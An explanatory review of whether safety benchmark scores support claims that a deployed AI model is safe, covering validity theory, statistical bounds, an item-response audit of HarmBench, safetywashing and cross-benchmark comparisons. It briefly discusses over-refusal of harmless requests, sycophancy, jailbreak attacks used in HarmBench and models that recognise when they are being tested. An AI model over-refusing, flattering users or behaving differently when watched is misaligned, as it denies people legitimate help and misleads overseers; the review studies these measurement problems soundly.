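# Benchmark scores as evidence that a deployed AI model is safe

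## What a benchmark score is and what it is used to claim

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights. Most AI benchmarks compare models' skill using mathematics problems, programming tasks or exam questions, and a higher score means more correct answers. A safety benchmark consists of situations in which a model could do harm, such as a request for help with a weapon, and its score is the share of cases in which the model behaves acceptably.

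Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. The EU AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, and in its requirements on the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. In American courts, an expert who relies on a score has to satisfy the *Frye* or the *Daubert* standard, the tests judges use to decide whether to admit scientific testimony. In all these settings, people use a model's test score to support a claim about its behaviour outside the test, which the score alone does not justify.

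### From one prompt to "this model is safe"

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot helps people commit crimes. Staff write 400 requests that the chatbot should refuse, including one that asks how to find the new address of an ex-girlfriend who moved to get away from the sender. They send each request to the language model behind the chatbot, a program that produces text in reply to text. A grader then marks each answer as a refusal or a failure. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code that check for an exact match with an expected answer, or a second language model with written marking instructions. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by 400. In this case the model refuses every request, so its failure rate is zero, and the developer announces that the model is safe.

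The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the average as

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is one of the n test items, yᵢ is the right response to it, and ℓ is the rule that turns a pair of responses into a mark. They call this average the empirical error. The expected error is the average mark over everything that could come from the same source as the test items. The developer in the example knows that the empirical error is 0. It does not know the expected error, and its announcement reaches further than either.

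Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats the move from a score to a claim as an argument in which every step needs its own evidence. He names four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain his scheme to people who train doctors and face a similar problem, since a trainee who does well on a simulator may not do well with patients.

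Scoring turns a model's answers into a number, and it fails when the grader errs. A program that looks only for an apology will pass a reply that apologises, says it cannot help and then explains how to search property records. A language model used as the grader can catch this, but it makes other mistakes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's grades with an expert's on 30 items from a test of chatbot replies in mental-health scenarios involving teenagers. The two agreed exactly on 77% of the items and disagreed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning that the wording did not state. With only 30 items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

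Kane uses "generalization" to mean the step from these 400 requests to others like them. (In machine learning the word usually describes an ability of the model, and *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) warns about this clash.) Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this step: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, violates the first condition. Writing the 400 requests by rewording 40 originals ten times each would violate the second, and the developer would have much less evidence than 400 independent requests would provide.

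Extrapolation is the step from a test result to a claim about how the model will behave in use. It can fail because real users write in many languages, return to a subject after twenty messages, paste in documents and lie about their purposes, and because some models recognise when they are being tested. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was long the central test in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking did not change. From this and similar studies, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how good any model is. A claim that a model is safe is of the second kind. It is useful to know that one chatbot gives dangerous advice less often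 than another, but that comparison doesn't show how often either of them gives it.

Even a developer that knew the exact failure rate in real use would still have to decide whether to release the model. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it is often high in healthy men, leads to needless biopsies, and finds cancers whose treatment often does not improve the outcome. A decision about an AI model likewise depends on facts that no benchmark contains. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly legal cost of copyright failures for a medium-sized platform by multiplying five factors: a benchmark failure rate of 0.6%, the share of queries that try to provoke such failures (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit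 (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000, which they offer as an illustration of orders of magnitude. Only the failure rate came from testing the model.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of an inference as a bridge with several spans, where the failure of one span can bring down the whole inference. Strengthening the spans that already hold is therefore wasted effort. Increasing the number of test requests from 400 to 40,000, for example, does not fix a grader that misreads apologies.

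### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

The evidence needed to support a claim based on a benchmark score depends on what the claim is about. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something that can be measured directly, such as the share of linear algebra questions in a particular textbook that a model answers correctly. A construct is an abstract attribute that can't be measured directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This result makes it plausible that the model can also answer the textbook questions, a claim about a criterion that anyone with the textbook can check. The same result is poor support for the claim that the model reasons as well as a human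 expert, which is about a construct, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems give little evidence of either.

Safety claims can also be about either a criterion or a construct. "Physicians would mark fewer than 1% of this chatbot's answers to medical questions as harmful" is about a criterion, though one that is expensive to measure. "This chatbot is trustworthy" and "this model is safe" are about constructs. Psychologists who study testing distinguish several kinds of validity, and which kind matters most depends on what the claim is about.

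Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. A model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" would do very well on many refusal tests, but it would also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process, because its score reflects sensitivity to vocabulary. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss a milder case, the widely used GSM8K set of grade-school math word problems. Its makers present it as a test of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same sort, a likely sign of contamination. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but ask for more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning.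 One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across several benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate strongly with each other, and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome. To establish it for a safety benchmark, researchers would record the scores of several models before release, count each model's misbehaviour in samples of real conversations afterwards, and check whether the two are correlated. Such studies are scarce even for benchmarks that measure skills. Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and find no evidence of predictive validity, because its makers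 had not compared accuracy on it with later performance on other specialised assessments.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for users, settings and systems other than those tested. If the 400 requests were single messages in English, the result may not hold for a conversation in Swahili that reaches the same request after an hour.

Salaudeen and colleagues insist that narrow benchmarks can still be useful. They quote Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can therefore support one claim but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues also cite Lissitz and Samuelsen, who hold that a test that reliably predicts a useful outcome is worth using even if theorists disagree about what it measures. By that standard, a regulator could rely on a safety benchmark without settling what harmlessness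 is, provided its failure rate reliably predicted misbehaviour after release across many models. Someone would first have to measure that misbehaviour, and the relationship might not hold for later models.

### Model and deployed system, capability and propensity

The claim "this model is safe" can refer to the model alone or to the deployed system built around it. A model is the trained network that turns input into output. Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the service), input and output filters, tools such as web search, and staff or software that monitor for abuse. Testing only the model can make the system look less safe than it is, because a filter may block a harmful answer that the model produces. It can also make the system look safer than it is, because a model with access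 to a browser and a mailbox can do damage that a model limited to text cannot. Yu and colleagues recommend shifting from testing models to testing systems. They also ask evaluators to record the exact version, date of access, settings and system prompt, because a label such as "GPT-4" covers many configurations and small changes to a prompt can alter judgments of safety.

The word "safe" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a model's capability, which is what it can do when pushed, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A locksmith can open most front doors but does not normally open them uninvited. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed this difference. The highest scores came from answers that the models rarely produced, so the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to on any given try.

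A developer can argue for safety on either ground, but each needs different evidence. To argue that a model cannot help with a dangerous task, evaluators need to have tried hard to make it succeed, with many attempts, good tools and skilled prompting; a low score after a weak effort proves little. To argue that a model does not do harm, they need to know how often it does so among the requests that users actually send. The 400 refusals are evidence about propensity, and only for the wording of those requests. They don't show what the model could do for someone who phrased the request better. A lapse can also do more harm when the model is more capable. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 far outperforms GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but that one may still judge GPT-5 less safe, because GPT-2 could not design a weapon for anybody.

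### What 400 clean answers allow

If a model refuses all 400 requests in a test, the result gives a statistical upper bound on its failure rate. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn request leads to a failure. If the requests are independent, the probability that all 400 pass is (1 − p)^400, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.746%. At any higher failure rate, a run without failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so 0.746% is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, statisticians approximate the bound after n trials without a failure as 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 trials.

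A popular chatbot may hold 10 million conversations. If each counts as one draw, a failure rate of 0.75% means 75,000 failures. That rate is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the clean test is compatible with anything from zero to 75,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, or 10 failures in those 10 million conversations, the developer would need about 3 million independent requests without a failure.

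The 0.75% bound holds only if the test requests came from the same distribution as the requests in use, which they hardly ever do. Test writers deliberately write harmful requests, whereas most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so the failure rate may be far lower in ordinary conversations than in the test. It may be far higher among people who set out to break the model. The bound also rises if the test items are not independent. If the 400 requests are 40 originals in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to whether the model fails, the bound is about 3/40, or 7.5%, and the ceiling rises to 750,000 failures. Grading errors have a similar but smaller effect. A grader that misses one failure in five raises the bound from 0.75% to about 0.93%.

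Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction for the mismatch between benchmarks and real use. For each category of request, they multiply the share that a model did not refuse by the category's share of real traffic, which they take from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up 5 in 10,000 queries, so about one query in 100,000 was an unrefused self-harm request. For sexual content, the refusal rate was 84.8% and the share of traffic 5.93%, which gives about 9 in 1,000, some 800 times as many. (The review prints 1.2 in 1,000 for this category, which does not match its own inputs.) Refusal rates that look similar can therefore mean very different exposure. Yu and colleagues also suggest reading benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. This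 conflicts with their own calculation, since multiplying by the share of traffic always gives a figure below the benchmark failure rate.

A single benchmark failure proves that a system can fail, provided that the grader was right and the configuration tested was the one in question. No number of passes proves that the system never fails, because the next request may produce a failure. Even a repeat of the same prompt may produce one, since language models normally choose their words partly by chance and may refuse a request on one occasion and grant it on the next. A single failure is still weak evidence of how often the system fails. One failure in 400 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.006% to 1.4%.

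### Two reviews of current practice

Two teams have counted how often benchmark makers attend to any of this. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. To check the coding, the team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice. Agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply.

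Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give harmlessness as an example. To mark answers, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, 17.1% used a language model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and that count is generous because it includes authors who only suggest that their design captures users' intentions better. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and 8.1% of them are alignment benchmarks. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review,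 which may be better or worse.

Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks. They coded 210 of them for the risks each one covers, how it quantifies those risks and how its measurements relate to the real world. They found that 170 (81%) test only for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts known to defeat safeguards. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar problems, and only 2 are designed to find unforeseen behaviour. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Most (143, or 68%) rely on single exchanges instead of conversations, and 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. The team describes its counts as indicative rather than exact.

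These two headline figures deserve different weight. Testing for known dangers is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when someone treats a good score as evidence about dangers the benchmark doesn't cover. Pass-or-fail scoring, however, permanently discards information about severity. It counts an insult and a usable recipe for nerve gas as one failure each, so two models with the same failure rate can differ enormously in the harm they would do. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

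Official guidance on benchmark evaluation is new. NIST, the American standards institute, described consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covers the several dimensions of safety and that developers apply consistently to the leading models. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes that test AI, issued a best-practice document for evaluators, which does not cover interpreting results or refusal testing.

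## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety: HarmBench and two comparisons of many benchmarks

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It averages each language model's scores on five sets of test items, and people commonly read that average as a measure of the model's safety. Four of the five sets test whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether those four sets measure a single tendency to refuse. Their audit, published in October 2026, covers 81 models, the newest from November 2025.

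Three of the four sets are saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the models tested. On AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, the mean pass rates lie between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passes almost every item. These sets might still separate weaker models. Saturation also doesn't mean that the models are safe, since a pass rate of 0.93 leaves seven failures in every hundred harmful requests. However, the audit's pass mark was strict. Two language models graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the top mark.

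HarmBench, the remaining set, has a mean pass rate of 0.67. The audit uses 398 of its 400 items. Of these, 199 are standard items, which are direct harmful requests, 99 are contextual items, which place the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 are copyright items, which are requests to reproduce protected text. The other three sets are saturated, so HarmBench provides most of HELM Safety's information about differences in refusal.

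### Item response theory

Stewart and colleagues start from a strict definition of measurement by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If one tendency to refuse stands behind the HarmBench score, it should account for which models pass which items. To check this, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. A plain average treats every item alike, whereas item response theory gives each item its own properties and estimates them together with the ability of each test-taker. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model i passes item j is

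P(pass) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The model's ability, in this case its tendency to refuse harmful requests, is θᵢ. The item's difficulty is bⱼ, and its discrimination, aⱼ, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If aⱼ is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below it passes 12% of the time. If aⱼ is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes poorly between the two models.

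The difficulty term matters because a low pass rate on one type of item doesn't prove that the type measures something different. A high-jump bar at two metres tests the same ability as a bar at one and a half. If a single ability explains all the responses, a model that beats another on the easy items should also tend to beat it on the hard ones. Suppose instead that one model is better at refusing direct requests and another is better at refusing requests hidden in a story. No single ranking of the two fits both facts. A researcher can then give each model several abilities and add up their effects:

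P(pass) = σ(Σₖ aⱼₖ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ))

where k runs over the abilities, which statisticians call dimensions or factors.

### One tendency to refuse, or several

To compare these possibilities, Stewart and colleagues hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones, repeating this for five random splits. Their main measure of error is log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual outcome, averaged over all hidden responses. A lower log-loss is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Reversing the logarithm turns a log-loss back into a typical probability (a geometric mean), which is easier to read.

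| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three factors: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
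| Seven factors: subjects such as cybercrime or harassment | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 is probably an artefact, so the drop to 0.258 may be smaller than it looks. A two-parameter model can reproduce the simpler model in the top row by giving every item the same discrimination, so when fitted properly, it should fit the training data at least as well. Here it fit worse. Its AIC, which adds twice the number of parameters to the misfit on the training data, was 25,806, against 17,158 for the simpler model, and its 398 extra parameters explain only 796 points of that difference. The fitting procedure most likely failed to find good parameter values.

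The fairer comparison, and the one Stewart and colleagues rely on, is with the three-parameter model, which also gives each item a minimum chance of a pass. The three-factor model lowers the log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258. This raises the typical probability assigned to the actual result from 72% to 77%, a modest gain that appears in all five splits. The data therefore rule out a single dimension, but they don't establish how many there are, because the seven-factor model does no better than the three-factor model within the margin of error.

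Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. In the three-factor model, the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues argue, plausibly, that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

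After the copyright items were removed, separate factors for standard and contextual items still predicted better than a one-dimensional model in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. The one-dimensional model was of the two-parameter type that had fitted badly on the full set, so even this small gain would need checking against a simpler model. The audit therefore gives good evidence that HarmBench combines refusal with memorisation, but much weaker evidence that refusing a direct request and refusing a disguised one are different attributes. An evaluator who dropped the copyright items could reasonably treat the rest as roughly one scale.

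### Equal scores from different behaviour

The mixture matters because models with the same score can behave very differently. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | Standard (199) | Contextual (99) | Copyright (100) | Total (398) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 199 | 0 | 68 | 267 (67%) |
| Model B | 100 | 99 | 68 | 267 (67%) |

Model A refuses every direct request but complies with every request placed inside a scenario. Model B refuses all of those but complies with about half of the direct requests. A school that expects pupils to type blunt questions would be better off with A, and a company that expects skilled abusers to use scenarios would be better off with B. Neither buyer could tell this from the models' total scores.

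Real models are unlikely to differ this much, given the correlation of 0.785 between the two factors. A more realistic pair would differ on copyright. One model might pass all 100 copyright items and 167 of the other 298, while another passes no copyright items and 267 of the others. Both again score 67%, but the first refuses 56% of the dangerous requests and the second refuses 90%. Treating these models as equals would mislead anyone who cares mainly about weapons or cybercrime. Reading the three scores separately would avoid this mistake.

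### Matching models from different developers

Stewart and colleagues ran another test that uses information from outside the table of responses. If HarmBench measures only a tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Psychometricians check school exams in the same way, for instance to find questions on which girls and boys of equal ability perform differently. They call such a difference differential item functioning.

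The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. It sorted them into three bands by estimated ability and looked within each band for items that one developer's models passed more often. The team simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference, and set the threshold for flagging an item so that only 5% of the simulations produced any flags. This threshold flagged 13 of the 398 items. When the team matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one flag remained.

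The fall from 13 to 1 fits the idea that the single score creates the differences. If one developer's models were stronger on copyright and the other's on direct requests, models with equal totals would differ on both types of item, and matching within each type would remove the effect. But the same fall could happen if the developers really differ. An ability estimated only from copyright items already includes any general advantage that a developer has on copyright, so matching on that ability hides the advantage. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the missing flags as proof that the developers' models are alike. Two flags on cybercrime items remained even when they matched models within that subject.

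This second test is the weaker half of the audit for other reasons too. Many of the 32 models it compares are successive versions of the same product, and the matching is only as accurate as the one-dimensional fit it relies on. The test also cannot show which developer's models are safer overall. A parallel comparison of closed and openly downloadable models produced no flags, although the closed models passed 77.6% of items and the open ones 50.7%.

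### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. A developer could then train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

To test for it, they needed a single number for general capability. They took 26 chat models and gave them 12 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled the results on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted more because of its units. Each model then has 12 coordinates, like a point in a space with 12 directions. Principal component analysis finds the line through that space along which the points spread out most. A model's capability score is its position on the line:

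capability scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ

where Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on test j and wⱼ is the weight that the line gives to that test. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and give only relative positions.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 0.675.

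| Safety benchmark | What raises the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with an automated suffix attack | Resisting the attack | −0.28 |
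| HarmBench with prompts refined by another model | Resisting the attack | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. These included two question-answering sets that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI systems more able than their supervisors. Scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, did not track capability. On HarmBench, more capable models did, if anything, slightly worse under attack. HarmBench may combine several behaviours, but it did not simply measure capability in this pool of models.

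Sometimes the scoring rule explains why a benchmark follows capability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

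where c is the stated confidence, p is the share of correct answers at that confidence, and E is an average. Only the first part is about calibration. A model that claims 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. A model that claims 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the more accurate one looks much better. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. A measure built from the first part alone correlated at 0.201.

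A safety property can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. Knowing which drugs interact dangerously, for example, makes a medical chatbot safer. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can track capability and still capture something desirable. But they argue that such a property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't solve.

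How much their objection matters therefore depends on what someone uses the score to claim. If the claim is that a model rarely repeats falsehoods, it doesn't matter whether the improvement came from safety work or from a larger training run. That difference is decisive for a claim that a developer's safety research has succeeded, so the developer should compare the same model before and after applying the new method. Averaging scores across benchmarks is also a problem, because a more capable model can gain on TruthfulQA while becoming more dangerous in the ways that WMDP tests.

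WMDP also shows that a benchmark's correlation with capability isn't enough to judge its usefulness. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and its scores correlate with capability as strongly as any in the table above. Ren and colleagues nevertheless consider it largely safe from safetywashing, because they are worried about safety scores that developers can raise simply by scaling up, and making a model more capable lowers its WMDP score.

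### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues published a broader comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy. To check construct validity, they tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts did. Campbell and Fiske proposed this method for psychological tests in 1959.

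Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four were saturated, and on the other four, a model's ranking depended on whether it followed the expected answer format. On one of these, a reading test called bAbI, models were instructed to answer in a single word, but the key had two-word answers for 52 of the 1,000 items. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

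Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer's good result on one bias benchmark therefore gives a buyer little reason to expect a good result on another.

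An analysis of individual items, again using item response theory, supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, the team compared predictions based on one shared ability with those based on a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random pass above a random fail. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.032 for pairs within a safety concept, compared with 0.012 for pairs within a capability concept. Both gains are small, so a shared ability still predicts a good deal, and the benchmarks disagree more clearly in their rankings.

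Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests are scored. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how much more two benchmarks agree when they share a concept and when they share a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model. Sharing a format was associated with about twice as large an increase in agreement as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

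For refusal benchmarks, the comparison can barely separate the effect of format from the effect of the concept being measured. In this group, every benchmark graded by a language model measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. That exception, a multiple-choice test from a collection called SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, which suggests that format affects the rankings. A better design would put the same harmful requests to the same models in several formats.

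The bias benchmarks come closer to that design, because several of them report separate results for race and gender. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two different tests of gender bias should agree more than the gender and race results of a single test. Instead, correlations within a benchmark exceeded correlations across benchmarks by 0.72 on average. A model may be fair or unfair on both race and gender, which would raise the agreement within each benchmark but wouldn't explain why different tests of gender bias agree so little.

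#### BBQ and the measurement of bias

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in a model release. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025 and the only one Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model may choose John, but an unbiased model may also choose him if it misreads the text.

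Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Some of that gap may arise because the other bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, which makes it easier for BBQ accuracy to correlate more strongly with benchmarks of something else.

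Earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest a cause. BBQ has ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, and disambiguated questions, which contain enough information to answer. Scores on the disambiguated questions correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated at −0.37. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a point of comparison, so average accuracy across both kinds depends on ordinary reading skill as well as the absence of stereotyping. A developer that wants to support a claim about bias should report scores on the ambiguous questions separately.

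#### Refusal and over-refusal

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. When both are scored so that higher is better, refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42. Models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to answer fewer of the harmless ones. In the item analysis, treating refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities gave a gain of 0.062, the largest for any pair of concepts.

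Some of this correlation could have come from the grader, which might have counted warnings as partial refusals. A model that adds warnings to every answer would then seem to partly refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Desai and colleagues had a second language model regrade four of the benchmarks, and the correlation became slightly stronger, at −0.48. The result therefore doesn't depend on one grader, though both graders could have made the same mistake.

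A refusal score therefore needs to be read with an over-refusal score, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on the HarmBench requests and be useless. But the correlation of −0.42 is only moderate, so a model could do well on both tests, and a developer can't excuse a poor result on either by calling the trade-off unavoidable.

In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The refusals are evidence of how the model tends to behave, so its low score doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

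### Concepts with several parts

Two sound safety tests may agree only weakly because they measure different parts of a broad concept, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either test is bad. Desai and colleagues compare the case with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and these need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Safety may be a concept of this kind. A model that protects private data need not be good at refusing to write malware, so a privacy test's disagreement with a malware test isn't a reason to reject it.

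This defence also applies to HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. But a composite needs weights that someone can justify. HarmBench's weights follow from the number of items of each type. Standard requests make up half the score, and contextual and copyright items about a quarter each. A user who thinks that leaking song lyrics matters far less than explaining how to make a poison has no reason to use these weights. Publishing the scores for each part separately lets users apply their own weights.

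The defence works less well for bias. Two benchmarks for gender bias should give related results unless their makers mean different things by the term. They may well, since one test concerns stereotypes in reading questions and another concerns income predictions for men and women. Either way, a developer that announces low gender bias based on one such test is claiming more than it measured.

### Small pools of related models

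All three studies base their conclusions on a limited number of models, many of them closely related. Eight of the 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' study are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes. Even if all 26 were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40, the study's threshold for a low value, would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.68. The strongest correlations, such as 0.82 for ETHICS and −0.88 for WMDP, remain clear despite this uncertainty, but the division between low and moderate correlations is much less certain.

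The HELM Safety audit covers 81 models, but three are dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some others appear both with and without extended reasoning. Such near-copies add little independent evidence. The hidden responses in the audit's prediction test also came from the same 81 models as the training responses, so the test shows how those models differ but not whether a new model would fit the pattern. Stewart and colleagues also did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own grading method, which might produce a different table of passes and failures.

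Desai and colleagues dealt with the problem most directly. They calculated confidence intervals for the correlations by resampling whole families of models, so that ten versions of one product would not count as ten independent data points. They also split the pool into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth kept its direction but became less precise. The sizes of the effects changed, however, with the gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts growing from 0.21 to 0.38 and the correlation between refusal and over-refusal weakening from −0.51 to −0.30. With so few models in each group, chance could explain much of the change. Developers may also have become better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case the older correlation would overstate the trade-off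 in current models.

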